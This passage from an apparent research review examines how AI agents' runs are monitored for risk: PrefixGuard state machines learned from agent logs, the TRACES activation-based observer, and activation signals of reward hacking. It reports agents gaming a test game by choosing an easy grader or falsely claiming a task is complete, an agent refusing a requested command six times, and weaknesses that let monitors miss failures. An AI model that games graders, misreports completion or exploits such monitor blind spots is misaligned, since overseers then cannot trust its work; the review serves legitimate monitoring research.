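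If two nodes have true risks of 0.10 and 0.35 and each has 100 independent prefixes, the test will fail to separate them about two times in three. If both true risks are 0.2, it will almost never separate them. Two separate states in a PrefixGuard machine therefore usually mean that the training data contained good evidence of a difference somewhere, but prefixes within a single state may still differ considerably in risk.

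The compatibility test works worst on rare behaviour. A node that only one run visited has an allowed difference of more than 1, so it can merge with any state. A branch whose risk is 0.3 higher than a state's needs at least 21 prefixes before the test can keep the two separate, even if the state has an enormous number of prefixes. Cho and colleagues' method deletes rare paths and this one merges them into existing states, so an auditor won't find them in either diagram.

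The test also ignores any event that has followed only one of the two nodes. Suppose the log contains refunds after *yes* but none after *read*, and the two nodes are otherwise equally risky. The algorithm can merge them, and the machine then treats an unapproved refund like an approved one. The merge creates a refund arrow after *read* that no logged run followed, and the arrow's risk estimate comes entirely from runs where the refund was approved.

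*FlexFringe* (2022), a description of software for learning automata, mentions that it may be a weakness of Alergia, the algorithm Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used, to test each pair of nodes separately. PrefixGuard also tests each pair separately. A single merge can require dozens of comparisons further down the tree, and one unlucky result blocks the merge even if the evidence as a whole supports it.

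Once the graph is complete, Huang and colleagues estimate each state's risk on separate calibration runs. They give every state five extra, imaginary prefixes that carry the average risk, so that rarely visited states don't get extreme values. If 8.7% of all prefixes are risky, a state with two visits, both risky, gets a risk of 0.35 instead of 1. A state with 200 visits, 150 of them risky, gets 0.73 instead of 0.75.

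### Two models with the same labels

The merging algorithm uses only the outcome labels and the events, which the GRU helped to shape. It does not use the GRU's scores, so the DFA is a second model of failure rather than a description of the GRU.

An auditor who sees that runs in state 7 fail 80% of the time learns something about those runs, but not why the GRU raised an alert on one of them, because the GRU may have reacted to a detail that the DFA doesn't record. But the DFA doesn't inherit the GRU's mistakes, and she can use it without the GRU's risk scores. Huang and colleagues write on their project page for the May version that the DFA is "not intended to be the strongest scorer" and that its purpose is to make the learned events inspectable.

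### Four benchmarks and 24 settings

The study uses 62,227 recorded runs, produced by 17 agent programs and 39 language models.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Runs | Tasks | Successful | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web browsing | 6,047 | 812 | 22.4% | 9.3 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 10,832 | 392 | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 10,951 | 89 | 27.5% | 32.4 |
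| TerminalBench | Command line | 34,397 | 89 | 32.2% | 36.9 |

Huang and colleagues test four to seven horizons on each benchmark, from three steps to unlimited, for a total of 24 settings. In each setting they train three monitors with different random seeds and build a DFA for each. They use about 70% of the runs for training and split the rest equally among choosing the best version of the network, calibration and testing. Building a DFA takes at most 16 seconds, so an organisation could rebuild one whenever its log grows.

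Every task in the test data also occurs in the training data, although the test runs are new. TerminalBench has nearly 400 runs per task, so a monitor could do fairly well by recognising tasks that most agents fail. The results therefore apply to an agent that repeats known kinds of work, and are weaker evidence about unfamiliar requests.

About 4,400 of the WebArena runs date from 2023, and about 1,600 come from newer agents. The May version of the study used a collection almost exactly as large as the 2023 set, and 7.9% of its runs succeeded. If the 2023 runs in the current collection succeed at that rate, the newer ones must succeed about 62% of the time. The monitor could then predict failure quite well by recognising which agent produced a trace, without learning anything about what goes wrong.

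### How well the states rank risk

The DFAs are small, averaging 5.0 to 32.3 states across the 24 settings, and they retain 90.9% of the GRU's AUPRC on average. The May version used a different merging rule, and its DFAs were larger, with 151 states on SkillsBench and 187 on TerminalBench. The table shows the shortest and longest horizons.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Random ranking | GRU's AUPRC | DFA's AUPRC | DFA's states |
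|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 0.298 | 0.836 | 0.776 | 23.7 |
| WebArena | Unlimited | 0.805 | 0.953 | 0.920 | 5.0 |
| τ²-bench | 3 | 0.087 | 0.699 | 0.638 | 14.0 |
| τ²-bench | Unlimited | 0.434 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 15.3 |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 0.087 | 0.591 | 0.506 | 10.0 |
| SkillsBench | Unlimited | 0.769 | 0.967 | 0.939 | 13.7 |
| TerminalBench | 3 | 0.070 | 0.556 | 0.398 | 17.7 |
| TerminalBench | Unlimited | 0.760 | 0.963 | 0.939 | 18.0 |

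The DFA scores well above a random ranking on runs not used to build the graph or estimate the risks. This is the clearest evidence so far that a machine with a couple of dozen states can separate higher from lower risk in agents' runs, at least when risk means task failure. The new runs also fit the machines. Across all the trained models, only 375 of 4.3 million test prefixes fell into the sink, the state for events the machine has no arrow for.

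The 90.9% somewhat overstates how well the DFAs do, because a random ranking would also retain much of the GRU's score when most prefixes are risky. If we subtract the random score from both models' scores, the DFAs keep on average about 85% of the GRU's advantage over random ranking. The lowest value is 67%, on TerminalBench with H = 3.

Part of the score also comes from the last step of each run, when a warning is useless. Huang and colleagues describe the final input in one of their τ²-bench examples as outcome-bearing, so the last prefix may be easy to classify. They report the AUPRC at H = 3 without final prefixes for one DFA per benchmark. It is 0.457 on τ²-bench and 0.179 on TerminalBench, compared with averages of 0.638 and 0.398 when final prefixes are included. Random rankings would score about 0.07 and 0.05 on these earlier prefixes. The states still distinguish riskier prefixes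 from safer ones before the last step, but much less sharply than the averages suggest.

One monitor used for comparison is a small recurrent network that reads only the name of each tool and the status of its result. At H = 3, the DFA ranks risk better than this network on three of the four benchmarks but worse on TerminalBench, where the DFA scores 0.398 and the network 0.489. With an unlimited horizon, the DFA does better on all four. Huang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, to estimate the chance of failure within three steps, and it scored between 0.080 and 0.450. These scores are rough because the model had no training examples and judged only 200 prefixes per benchmark, but the DFA scored much higher on every benchmark.

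### Where the accuracy is lost

The DFA receives hard events instead of the probabilities the GRU receives, and it has a few states instead of a hidden vector. Huang and colleagues separate what is lost through each difference on SkillsBench by giving the trained GRU the same hard events.

| Horizon | GRU | GRU with hard events | DFA | Lost to hard events | Lost to merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
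| 3 | 0.591 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.628 | 0.622 | 0.549 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| 32 | 0.808 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.003 | 0.054 |
| Unlimited | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.027 |

At H = 3, hard events account for about 40% of the loss. Over all seven horizons they account for about 14%, and merging accounts for the rest. "Merging" here covers everything that separates the GRU from the DFA once both read the same symbols, including the DFA's use of counts to estimate risk. Still, the alphabet is not the main problem on SkillsBench. At most horizons the GRU works almost as well with hard events, so a researcher could also apply Weiss and colleagues' query method to the hard-event GRU and get an automaton that describes the network itself.

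Using an alphabet of events lowers the score only slightly. A GRU that reads the full list of word weights instead of events scores 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher on average, depending on the benchmark.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues raises doubts about how much the states contribute beyond the events. They trained a simple network whose only input is the probabilities for the current event, with no memory of earlier ones. A GRU, which adds memory, does better than this network on the same events in 21 of the 24 settings. But the network without memory outperforms the DFA in 17 of the 24, including all those on WebArena and TerminalBench. On τ²-bench, the DFA does better at five of the six horizons.

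The comparison somewhat favours the simple network, because it receives probabilities and a step's record can include some earlier context. A fairer comparison would use a table with one risk for each hard event. If this table ranked risk as well as the DFA, the auditor could read its 16 or 32 rows and ignore the DFA's transitions. In customer service, at least, the history held in the states seems to be useful.

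### Machines that rank well and never alert

Huang and colleagues set the alert threshold to allow a false-alarm rate of 10%. They find the highest score in each successful calibration run, then choose a threshold at which at most about a tenth of those runs would have triggered an alert. The table shows the results on the test runs at H = 3, counting only alerts before the last step. Lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alert, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

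| Benchmark | GRU's false alarms | GRU's failures caught | GRU's lead | DFA's false alarms | DFA's failures caught | DFA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| τ²-bench | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 99.6% | 12.8% |
| SkillsBench | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% | 4.0% | 38.7% | 2.9% |
| TerminalBench | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% | 6.4% | 96.3% | 13.0% |

On WebArena, the DFA has its highest AUPRC at this horizon but never raises an alert. At most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs may exceed the threshold, but between 15 and 62 of the 136, depending on the machine, pass through the riskiest state. An alert in that state would therefore break the limit. Lowering the threshold to include other states would only add false alarms, so the threshold has to lie above every state's risk.

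The GRU avoids this because its scores are fine-grained. Across the 136 runs, the highest score in each run takes at least 135 different values, so the threshold can fall between the 12th and 13th highest. With the DFA, it takes between 3 and 23 values, and a group of runs shares the top one.

A state can cause this problem even when it is very risky. In one SkillsBench machine for H = 32, the riskiest state has a risk of 0.88, and nearly 4,000 calibration prefixes end in it. Of the 301 successful calibration runs, 36 visit this state, which exceeds the limit of 29. Failed runs can supply most of such a state's prefixes by staying in it for many steps, but a successful run counts as a false alarm if it enters the state even once.

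Huang and colleagues follow one failed run through this machine, a 96-step attempt to translate a program from Python to Scala. The GRU raises its first alert at step 3. The DFA enters its riskiest state at step 83 and stays there for the next three steps, but raises no alert because its threshold is just above that state's risk.

In seven of the 24 settings, none of the three DFAs ever alerts. These are all four settings on WebArena and the three longest horizons on SkillsBench. Some machines would alert if the limit were somewhat higher. The one in the example would alert at a limit of 13%, while the limit needed on WebArena ranges from about 12% to 46%. A stricter merge test also reduces the number of machines that never alert, but it produces machines with more states.

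Another remedy for tied scores is to choose at random among the tied cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook that covers this kind of threshold, explains that ties make the threshold more cautious than necessary and that random choice restores the intended rate. Here the monitor would alert on a random four fifths or so of the runs that reach the riskiest state in the SkillsBench machine, but it could alert on only about a fifth in the worst WebArena machine. An auditor might also find it hard to defend a system that stops one run and lets through another with the same path.

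The lack of an alarm matters less when an auditor is choosing which runs to read. She can start with those that spent the longest in the riskiest state, without setting an alarm threshold.

Catching failures just before the end is easy on τ²-bench and TerminalBench, where the DFA's alarms look excellent. An anomaly detector catches every failed run on both by measuring only how unusual the run's mix of tool calls and statuses is, with false-alarm rates of 8.7% on τ²-bench and 6.9% on TerminalBench. The detector's lead is only 8.2% and 4.2% respectively, so the DFA's advantage is that it alerts earlier. This advantage grows with the horizon. With an unlimited horizon on τ²-bench, a DFA with about 15 states catches 83.6% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 7.0%, with a lead of 43.6%, which is early enough that an organisation could act on the warning.

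### Choosing the alert states directly

A risk threshold adds states to the DFA's alert set in order of risk. Huang and colleagues also try choosing the alert states by how well they match the GRU's alerts. They sort the states by the share of each state's calibration prefixes on which the GRU alerts, add them one at a time, and keep the set whose alerts agree best with the GRU's.

Suppose a machine has three states and the GRU alerts on 180 prefixes in total:

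| State | Prefixes | GRU alerts | Precision with this state added | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| B | 200 | 80 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| C | 700 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The method would choose A and B because that pair gives the highest F1. Like fidelity in the earlier example, precision and recall compare the DFA's alerts with the GRU's, not with the outcomes.

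With this selection, the machines that had raised no alerts now raise them. At every horizon on all four benchmarks, the chosen states cover more than half of the prefixes on which the GRU alerts. On SkillsBench one or two states are usually enough, and they reach an average recall of 85% and precision of 77% across the horizons. Most of the DFA's alerts on τ²-bench and TerminalBench also coincide with the GRU's. On WebArena recall is high, but fewer than half of the DFA's alerts coincide with the GRU's at every finite horizon. The DFA tends to alert before the GRU in some settings and after it in others.

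The drawback is that nothing limits false alarms any more. If the states selected on WebArena include the riskiest one, between 11% and 46% of the successful calibration runs would trigger an alert, and each additional state could raise that share. The GRU's threshold doesn't limit the DFA's false alarms, because the DFA also alerts on prefixes where the GRU doesn't.

An auditor could combine the two ideas by looking for the set of states that catches the most failures while no more than 12 of the 136 successful runs enter any of them. Unlike a threshold, such a set may leave out the riskiest state and include a slightly less risky one that successful runs rarely visit. She would need fresh runs to check the false-alarm rate, because a search through many possible sets will find some that meet the limit by chance. The existing DFAs have the same weakness to a lesser degree, since Huang and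 colleagues use the same calibration runs to estimate the state risks and to set the threshold. Only the GRU's threshold has a statistical guarantee, which holds on average for future runs that resemble the calibration runs.

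## Risk states read from a model's internal activations

PrefixGuard builds its states from an agent's log. A language model also produces activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token (a word or part of a word). If some of these numbers track how dangerous a run has become, a researcher might find risk states there instead.

The auditor could read the activations of the acting model, which chooses the agent's actions. These may show something about why it acts, but reading them requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. She could instead use an observer, a second language model that reads the trace and takes no part in the run. An observer works for any agent with a log, but its activations show how the observer represents the text, not what the acting model computed.

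### An observer with eight mechanisms

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, use an observer to warn of harm before a run ends. It is either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-4B, two small open models, and its weights stay fixed. Their system, also called TRACES, works in four steps:

1. The observer reads the trace, and the system saves the activations of one late layer at every agent action.
2. A small network compresses these activations into a code of 256 numbers, z. The system compares z with a bank of eight "mechanisms", each of which has a centre c and a set U of eight directions in which its examples tend to vary. The score for a mechanism is α × cos(z, c) + β × ‖Uᵀ(z − c)‖². It rises when z points the same way as the centre, and also when z lies far from the centre along the mechanism's own directions.
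3. The eight scores become weights that add up to 1. An action might be 60% mechanism 2 and 30% mechanism 7, for example.
4. A GRU reads the scores, the weights, the code, a projection of the original activations, and how all of these have changed since the previous action. It then outputs the probability that the run is unsafe.

The bank learns without safety labels, by reconstructing the codes from a few mechanisms at a time. Only the GRU learns from labels, one per run. In safe runs, it is trained to give every prefix a low score. In unsafe runs, a prefix that covers a fraction t/T of the run has the training weight [(t/T − ρ)/(1 − ρ)]^γ, or zero before the fraction ρ. If ρ were 0.4 and γ were 1, a prefix at 70% of the run would have half the weight of the complete run. Another training term rewards the GRU for scoring later prefixes of an unsafe run above earlier ones. A rising score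 during an unsafe run is therefore weak evidence of where the danger lies, because training encourages scores to rise wherever it occurs.

### What the gain of 19.3 points measures

Li and colleagues test TRACES on ATBench, the safety benchmark that Cho and colleagues also used, and on ASSEBench. ASSEBench has 1,476 safety records and 817 security records, and a stricter version of its safety set relabels the ambiguous cases. The main measure is the average AUROC after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run, multiplied by 100, so a random ranking scores 50.

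The paper compares TRACES with eleven baselines, including general language models acting as judges, guard models that label content safe or unsafe, and auditors designed for agents.

| Benchmark | Best baseline | Its score | TRACES with Qwen | TRACES with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG (Llama) | 62.9 | 82.2 | 77.9 |
| ASSEBench safety | AgentAuditor | 67.3 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| ASSEBench safety, strict | GPT-5.2 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
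| ASSEBench security | AgentDoG (Llama) | 79.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |

The gain of up to 19.3 points on ATBench (82.2 against 62.9) is between systems built on different models. When both use the same model, TRACES beats AgentDoG on ATBench by 23.4 points with Qwen and 15.0 with Llama. Part of this gain comes from training TRACES on prefixes of runs, whereas the researchers fine-tuned AgentDoG to label whole runs. When they removed the prefix term from TRACES's training, the Llama version fell from 77.9 to 71.0, still well above AgentDoG.

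The Llama version flagged 41% of ATBench's unsafe runs before the last action, and 76% of its early warnings were correct. In a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs, that works out to 41 unsafe runs caught and 13 false alarms.

Some of the risk score's mistakes would worry an auditor. In one safe run, the score jumps just after the agent confirms that a payee is genuine, before it sends a payment reminder. In an unsafe run, the score stays low throughout, even though a user tells the agent to ignore credit limits and the agent generates 10,000 synthetic profiles.

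The scores also fall when the training data comes from a different benchmark than the test. A Qwen version trained only on ATBench scored 62.7 on ASSEBench safety and 69.7 on ASSEBench security, compared with 76.9 and 96.9 when trained on the matching data. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an observer's activations once per run. The probe's macro-F1 on ATBench, the average of its F1 values for safe and unsafe runs, was 93.5% when the training data included other ATBench runs and 59.8% when it didn't.

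The same study has the cleanest evidence that an observer's activations contain information an event alphabet can miss. Jiao and Anderson compared pairs of runs with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the called tool, which lacked some information in one run. The guard models' own verdicts ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance, but a single direction in the activations ranked it higher in up to 94% of pairs inside the guards and 98% inside general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the run never called, the ranking was close to chance. An automaton that reads only tool names would put both runs of each pair in the same state.

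They also found that the direction for unsafe tool use is almost perpendicular to the direction for openly harmful content. A single risk value per state would therefore combine two dangers that the observer represents separately.

### Do the mechanisms separate risk?

The eight mechanisms are the part of TRACES that most resembles a set of states. To interpret them, Li and colleagues ranked all of ATBench's agent actions by how strongly they activated each mechanism. They then counted how many of the top examples came from unsafe runs, and summarised by hand what these had in common.

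| Mechanism | Top examples from unsafe runs | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | 96.7% | A tool returns irrelevant pages and the agent keeps collecting data |
| M7 | 90.0% | Repeated irrelevant results, followed by retries |
| M0 | 90.0% | Retrieval fails and the agent continues its analysis |
| M5 | 83.3% | The agent uses unreliable data in later analysis |
| M6 | 56.7% | Access with credentials to accounts and personal details |
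| M1 | 56.7% | Early information gathering |
| M4 | 46.7% | Analysis continues after partial or unreliable results |

These summaries are much easier to understand than "event 7". But about half of the runs are unsafe, so the last three mechanisms hardly differ from the average. The summaries of the four risky mechanisms describe nearly the same situation, in which the agent carries on after bad data. ATBench's runs are synthetic, so this pattern may partly reflect how its creators made runs unsafe. The percentages also cover only the actions that activated each mechanism most strongly, apparently just 30 per mechanism, so they are weak evidence about ordinary actions.

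A better test is to give the GRU only the mechanism features, which lowers its ATBench score from 77.9 to 57.9. The original activations alone score 72.0. With only the mechanism features, the GRU flagged 58 of the 99 unsafe runs early, but it also flagged about 49 of the 101 safe ones. Most of the information about risk is therefore in the unnamed activations. The score also depends on the number of mechanisms. With Qwen on ASSEBench safety, it is 80.5 for four mechanisms, 76.9 for eight and 69.7 for twenty. Li and colleagues chose eight rather than four because a smaller bank might merge different patterns and be less informative to a reader.

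### Reward-hacking signals in the acting model

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing the intended task. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) look for signs of it in the acting model's own activations in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*. Their clearest results come from agents built on five fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model. They trained Control on harmless examples, Hack on examples of reward hacking, and Mix05, Mix10 and Mix50 on data with increasing proportions of hacking examples.

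A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier trained to tell Control from Hack then gives each token of the agent's reasoning a score between 0 and 1. A high score means that the activations resemble those of the Hack version, but it does not show that the agent is about to cheat.

The agents play a text-based household game to which the researchers added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. Because cheating is an explicit action, the game can label the next step as an exploit without relying on the monitor. A broader label, "bad action", also covers invalid and counterproductive moves. A logistic regression predicts the next step's label from the activation scores, the model's uncertainty about its next token (entropy), and context such as the previous action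 and the amount of reasoning allowed.

Bad actions make up 53% of the 7,322 steps. Activation scores barely help to predict them, with an AUPRC of 0.549 against 0.530 for a random ranking. Entropy alone reaches 0.632, and all the signals with context reach 0.693. Exploits make up 2.5% of steps. For these, activation scores alone reach 0.134, activation plus entropy reaches 0.156, and all the signals with context reach 0.137. Context therefore helps to predict bad actions much more than exploits.

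The five versions show how poorly the activation score works as a measure of risk by itself:

| Version | Steps | Mean activation score | Reported exploit rate | Chose easy grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Mix05 | 609 | 0.816 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 609 | 0.283 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Mix50 | 609 | 0.894 | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Hack | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.9% | 1.0% |

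Hack has the highest activation score but rarely cheats, while Mix50 has a slightly lower score and cheats far more often. The reported exploit rates seem to count each exploit twice, because 45% of 609 steps would be 274 exploits, but the prediction data contain only 184 from all five versions. Halving the rates gives about the right total and doesn't change how the versions rank.

Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a hidden disposition that leads to an exploit only when the environment allows it, so a high score is harmless at a step where no easy grader is available. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the table, because all five versions played the same game and differed only in their training. Running one version with and without the easy grader would test the interpretation directly.

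The pooled predictions have another weakness. Mix50 produced about three quarters of the exploits, so a monitor that only identified which steps came from Mix50, and ranked those first, would have an AUPRC of at least 0.17, higher than any of the three exploit results above. Some evidence suggests that the score also identifies risky moments within one version. In one setting with Mix50 alone, it reached an AUPRC of 0.796 against a base rate of 0.465, but this was the best of several settings and included only 39 exploits.

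### Clusters with transitions between them

Other researchers have turned activations into discrete states, mostly for written reasoning rather than tool use. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) divide a model's reasoning into steps, use 64 numbers to summarise the activations up to each step, and group these summaries into five clusters. They then count the transitions between clusters to build a Markov chain. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) follows the same approach.

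Yu and colleagues name the clusters by hand and cite their typical order as support for the names. But their method adds each step's activations to a running total in which none of the 64 numbers can fall. Later steps therefore tend to land in different clusters from earlier ones, whatever the model is doing. The names don't fit the order very well either, since "answer synthesis" comes third of five and "scenario description" fourth. Yu and colleagues don't test whether any state leads to more wrong answers.

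Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether their states predict a bad outcome. They planted misinformation in the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and measured each model's belief in it after every sentence. Their statistical model has three states, for rejecting the misinformation, being uncertain and accepting it, with a probability for each move between states. It predicted with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma whether the language model would end up accepting the misinformation. A GRU, a type of recurrent neural network, reached 68% and 65%.

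Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding risk states in activations, but the researchers chose the three regimes after looking at the belief scores, and the agent had no tools. The regime alone also isn't enough to predict the next activations, because within each regime they depend on the current ones. When Carson and Reisizadeh removed this dependence from a related model with four regimes, the share of variation in the next activations that the model explained fell from 74% to 35%. A model that kept the dependence but had only one regime explained 58%.

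In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cluster the activations of gpt-oss-20b as it acts as an agent looking for a key and a door in a small grid. They repeatedly interrupt its reasoning to see which move it currently prefers. Several clusters are more common when the preference changes, but they are the same clusters whether the agent switches from a good move to a bad one or the reverse. An auditor could use these clusters to see that the agent is changing its mind, but not whether the risk is rising.

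The same study shows that a readable signal may give little control over behaviour. Okcu and colleagues could predict fairly well from the activations how settled the agent's choice was. But when they pushed those activations towards a particular move, the agent chose it in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random push. Wilhelm and Kao had more success when they subtracted the reward-hacking direction from the activations, which reduced cheating in Mix10 and Mix50, though not in every setting they tried.

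### What is missing for an automaton

TRACES lacks the discrete events and states of a DFA, since its mechanisms are overlapping weights and its memory is the GRU's list of 256 numbers. Wilhelm and Kao calculate a new risk at every step and don't define states or transitions. The Markov chains built from clusters have states, but no event determines which state comes next. *SafetyDrift* (2026) combines discrete risk levels with a Markov chain, but it defines the levels from the agent's actions, not its activations.

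Assigning each activation to its nearest cluster has the problem Kolen described, where the same symbol can lead from one cluster to several others. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) extracts machines from recurrent networks and splits such clusters, which adds states.

A researcher could label each action with its strongest TRACES mechanism and run Huang and colleagues' merging algorithm on the resulting sequences. The events of the resulting DFA would already have readable descriptions. But the DFA would probably be poor at distinguishing risky behaviour from safe behaviour, because it would receive only one label per action, and even a GRU with the full mechanism features scored only 57.9 on ATBench. Training the mechanisms on safety labels, as PrefixGuard trains its events on task outcomes, might help, but the mechanisms might then be harder to describe.

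## Whether auditors can read and use the states

The claim that auditors can read a state machine may mean that they can trace a run from state to state, that they can say what a state means in terms of the agent's work, or that they find problems more accurately or more quickly with the diagram than without it. These abilities don't guarantee one another. An auditor can trace a path through fourteen numbered states without knowing what any of them stands for, or understand every state and still overlook a wrong refund.

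### Two attempts to repair a phone

Huang and colleagues illustrate their DFA with two runs of the same τ²-bench task, in which a customer's phone can't send picture messages. Both runs start with the same diagnosis and a top-up of the customer's data. The successful agent then checks the phone's settings and switches the network mode to 4G/5G, and picture messages work again. The other agent calls a tool that isn't available, repeats earlier repairs and hands the customer over with the phone still on 2G.

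In the diagram, the two paths start the same way and then diverge. The failed run enters state 6, which has a risk of 0.965, at step 13 and triggers the first alert. It passes through other states during further repairs and returns to state 6 at step 19, just before the run ends. The successful run stays in the low-risk state 8 while the agent fixes the phone.

This is easy to follow, but the learned events have no preset meaning and 2G doesn't appear in the diagram. An auditor therefore has to match the states to the recorded steps to find out what went wrong. Sometimes the steps aren't enough either. For another customer with the same complaint, the path ends in a loop of troubleshooting, and Huang and colleagues used the backend records to establish that roaming was still switched off.

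She also needs to know that 0.965 is the estimated chance that the run will fail within three more steps. This run continued for seven more, so the prefix at step 13 counts as safe under the labels for H = 3, although the warning was useful.

An auditor's notes about state 6 apply only to this machine, because retraining the monitor changes the numbering of states and events. Retraining can also change the step at which the warning appears. In one TerminalBench run, the agent refused six times to give the single command that the software asked for. Two of the three DFAs trained with different seeds raised an alert at step 1, and the third raised one only when the run ended.

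### What AI reviewers found in 500 failed runs

Huang and colleagues sampled 125 failed test runs from each of their four benchmarks to see how often the states correspond to something recognisable. AI agents, not people, read each trace together with its path through the DFA, looked for five patterns of failure, and recorded how each pattern appeared in the path.

Of the 500 runs, 224 received one or more labels. Another 129 showed only other problems, and 147 didn't contain enough evidence to judge. "Not separated" means the path did not distinguish the conditions that mattered, so the reviewer had to rely on the text.

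| Pattern | Runs | Appears as a loop | Appears as a move between states | Not separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated repairs that don't work | 119 | 65 | 51 | 3 |
| Ignored feedback | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated misuse of a tool | 23 | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Partial progress | 113 | 0 | 43 | 70 |
| Stopping with a problem unsolved | 160 | 21 | 101 | 38 |

The DFA is good at showing repetition, because an agent that keeps trying the same thing tends to loop in the diagram. It is much worse at showing partial progress, where the agent fixes one thing but leaves another necessary thing undone. In one pair of retail runs, both are in state 4 after step 12, although one agent has just arranged the return of a bookshelf and a puzzle and the other has only looked up the order. The second agent never requests that return, and its run fails. The merging algorithm groups prefixes by risk, so a state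 need not record which of the customer's requests are still open. Danesh and colleagues found a similar mixture of meanings in the minimised machines for game-playing policies.

These counts are weak evidence that a person could interpret the states. The reviewers had the full trace in front of them, so the counts measure how often a known problem can be located on the path, not how often someone would recognise it from the path alone. The review covered only failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often the same loops occur in successful ones. Even in those failed runs, the agent later recovered from 16 of the 23 episodes of tool misuse. The results for repairs and partial progress also come mostly from customer service, which supplied 75 of the 119 runs with repairs and 90 of the 113 with partial progress.

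### Adding a rule to the machine

An auditor who finds a state too coarse can refine it with a rule. Huang and colleagues use the rule that an agent must read something between any two changes it makes. An automaton with three states (ready, awaiting a read, and rule broken) can track this. It runs alongside the DFA on the same events, and each combined state is a pair, such as "state 9, awaiting a read". A DFA with 14 states and this rule automaton can form at most 42 pairs.

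State 9 has a risk of 0.138 by itself, but the rule splits it into three groups:

| Rule automaton | Visits to state 9 | Risk of failure within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ready | 283 | 0.098 |
| Awaiting a read | 53 | 0.158 |
| Rule broken | 69 | 0.308 |

The rule therefore separates higher-risk from lower-risk cases within a state and gives each group a plain description. It also raises this machine's AUPRC from 0.457 to 0.510 when final prefixes are left out. On TerminalBench, a rule against two format warnings in a row made almost no difference (0.179 to 0.181).

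However, the plain descriptions can mislead, because someone had to decide by hand which learned events count as reads and which as changes. In one of the paper's examples, the agent resets the phone's network settings, reboots it, toggles mobile data, enables roaming, and then checks whether the phone can send picture messages. The reboot and the final check share an event, which the researchers labelled as a change. The other three actions count as neither reads nor changes. The machine therefore flags a rule violation at step 5, when the agent finally checked its work. The verdict is reasonable, because the agent had made several changes in a row, but it would send an auditor to the wrong step.

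For retail runs, Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by writing rules about actual tool calls and replies. The five rules cover whether the order's status allows the operation, whether replacement lists match, whether the quantity is right, whether the replacement item is available, and where the refund goes. At least one rule was broken in 21 of 265 successful runs and 19 of 94 failed runs, so a low risk of failure is not evidence of compliance. Twelve of the 21 successful runs broke the rule on order status, and six broke the rule on refunds. In five of the 21, the shop's software never rejected the agent's calls, so an auditor should look there first for actual harm.

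A broken rule doesn't explain a failure either. In one task, a customer wants to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and prefers the exchange if only one is possible. Accepting either request changes the order's status, which blocks the other. One agent makes the return first, and another makes the exchange first. Both then attempt the blocked request, breaking the same rule in state 2 of the DFA, but only the agent that made the exchange first succeeds at the task.

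The learned DFA's contribution to this audit is less clear. Huang and colleagues also ran separately compiled rule automata, which reproduced all 1,795 verdicts (five rules for each of 359 runs). An auditor who already has the rules could therefore get the count of 21 by checking the log directly. The DFA can show her where violations fall among the risk states. However, the combined machine may contain paths that no run followed, so the researchers had to confirm every violation in the original trace.

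The auditor also has to get the rules right. Huang and colleagues found the five rules by inspecting failures among the same runs, and had to narrow one after discovering a permitted exception.

### How well people judge formal rules

Researchers often assume that people can understand a system described in formal rules. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a family of formal languages for conditions on behaviour over time. None had tested it on people other than their authors. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar criticism of abstract policy graphs, which summarise a policy as moves between a few groups of states.

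Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 people. Each participant saw starting positions in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a rule limiting what the blue team could do. They had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that obeyed the rule. They could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it permitted a losing plan. An auditor faces much the same question when she asks whether every path that a diagram allows is safe.

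On average, participants got 45% right (standard deviation 20 percentage points), compared with 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English.

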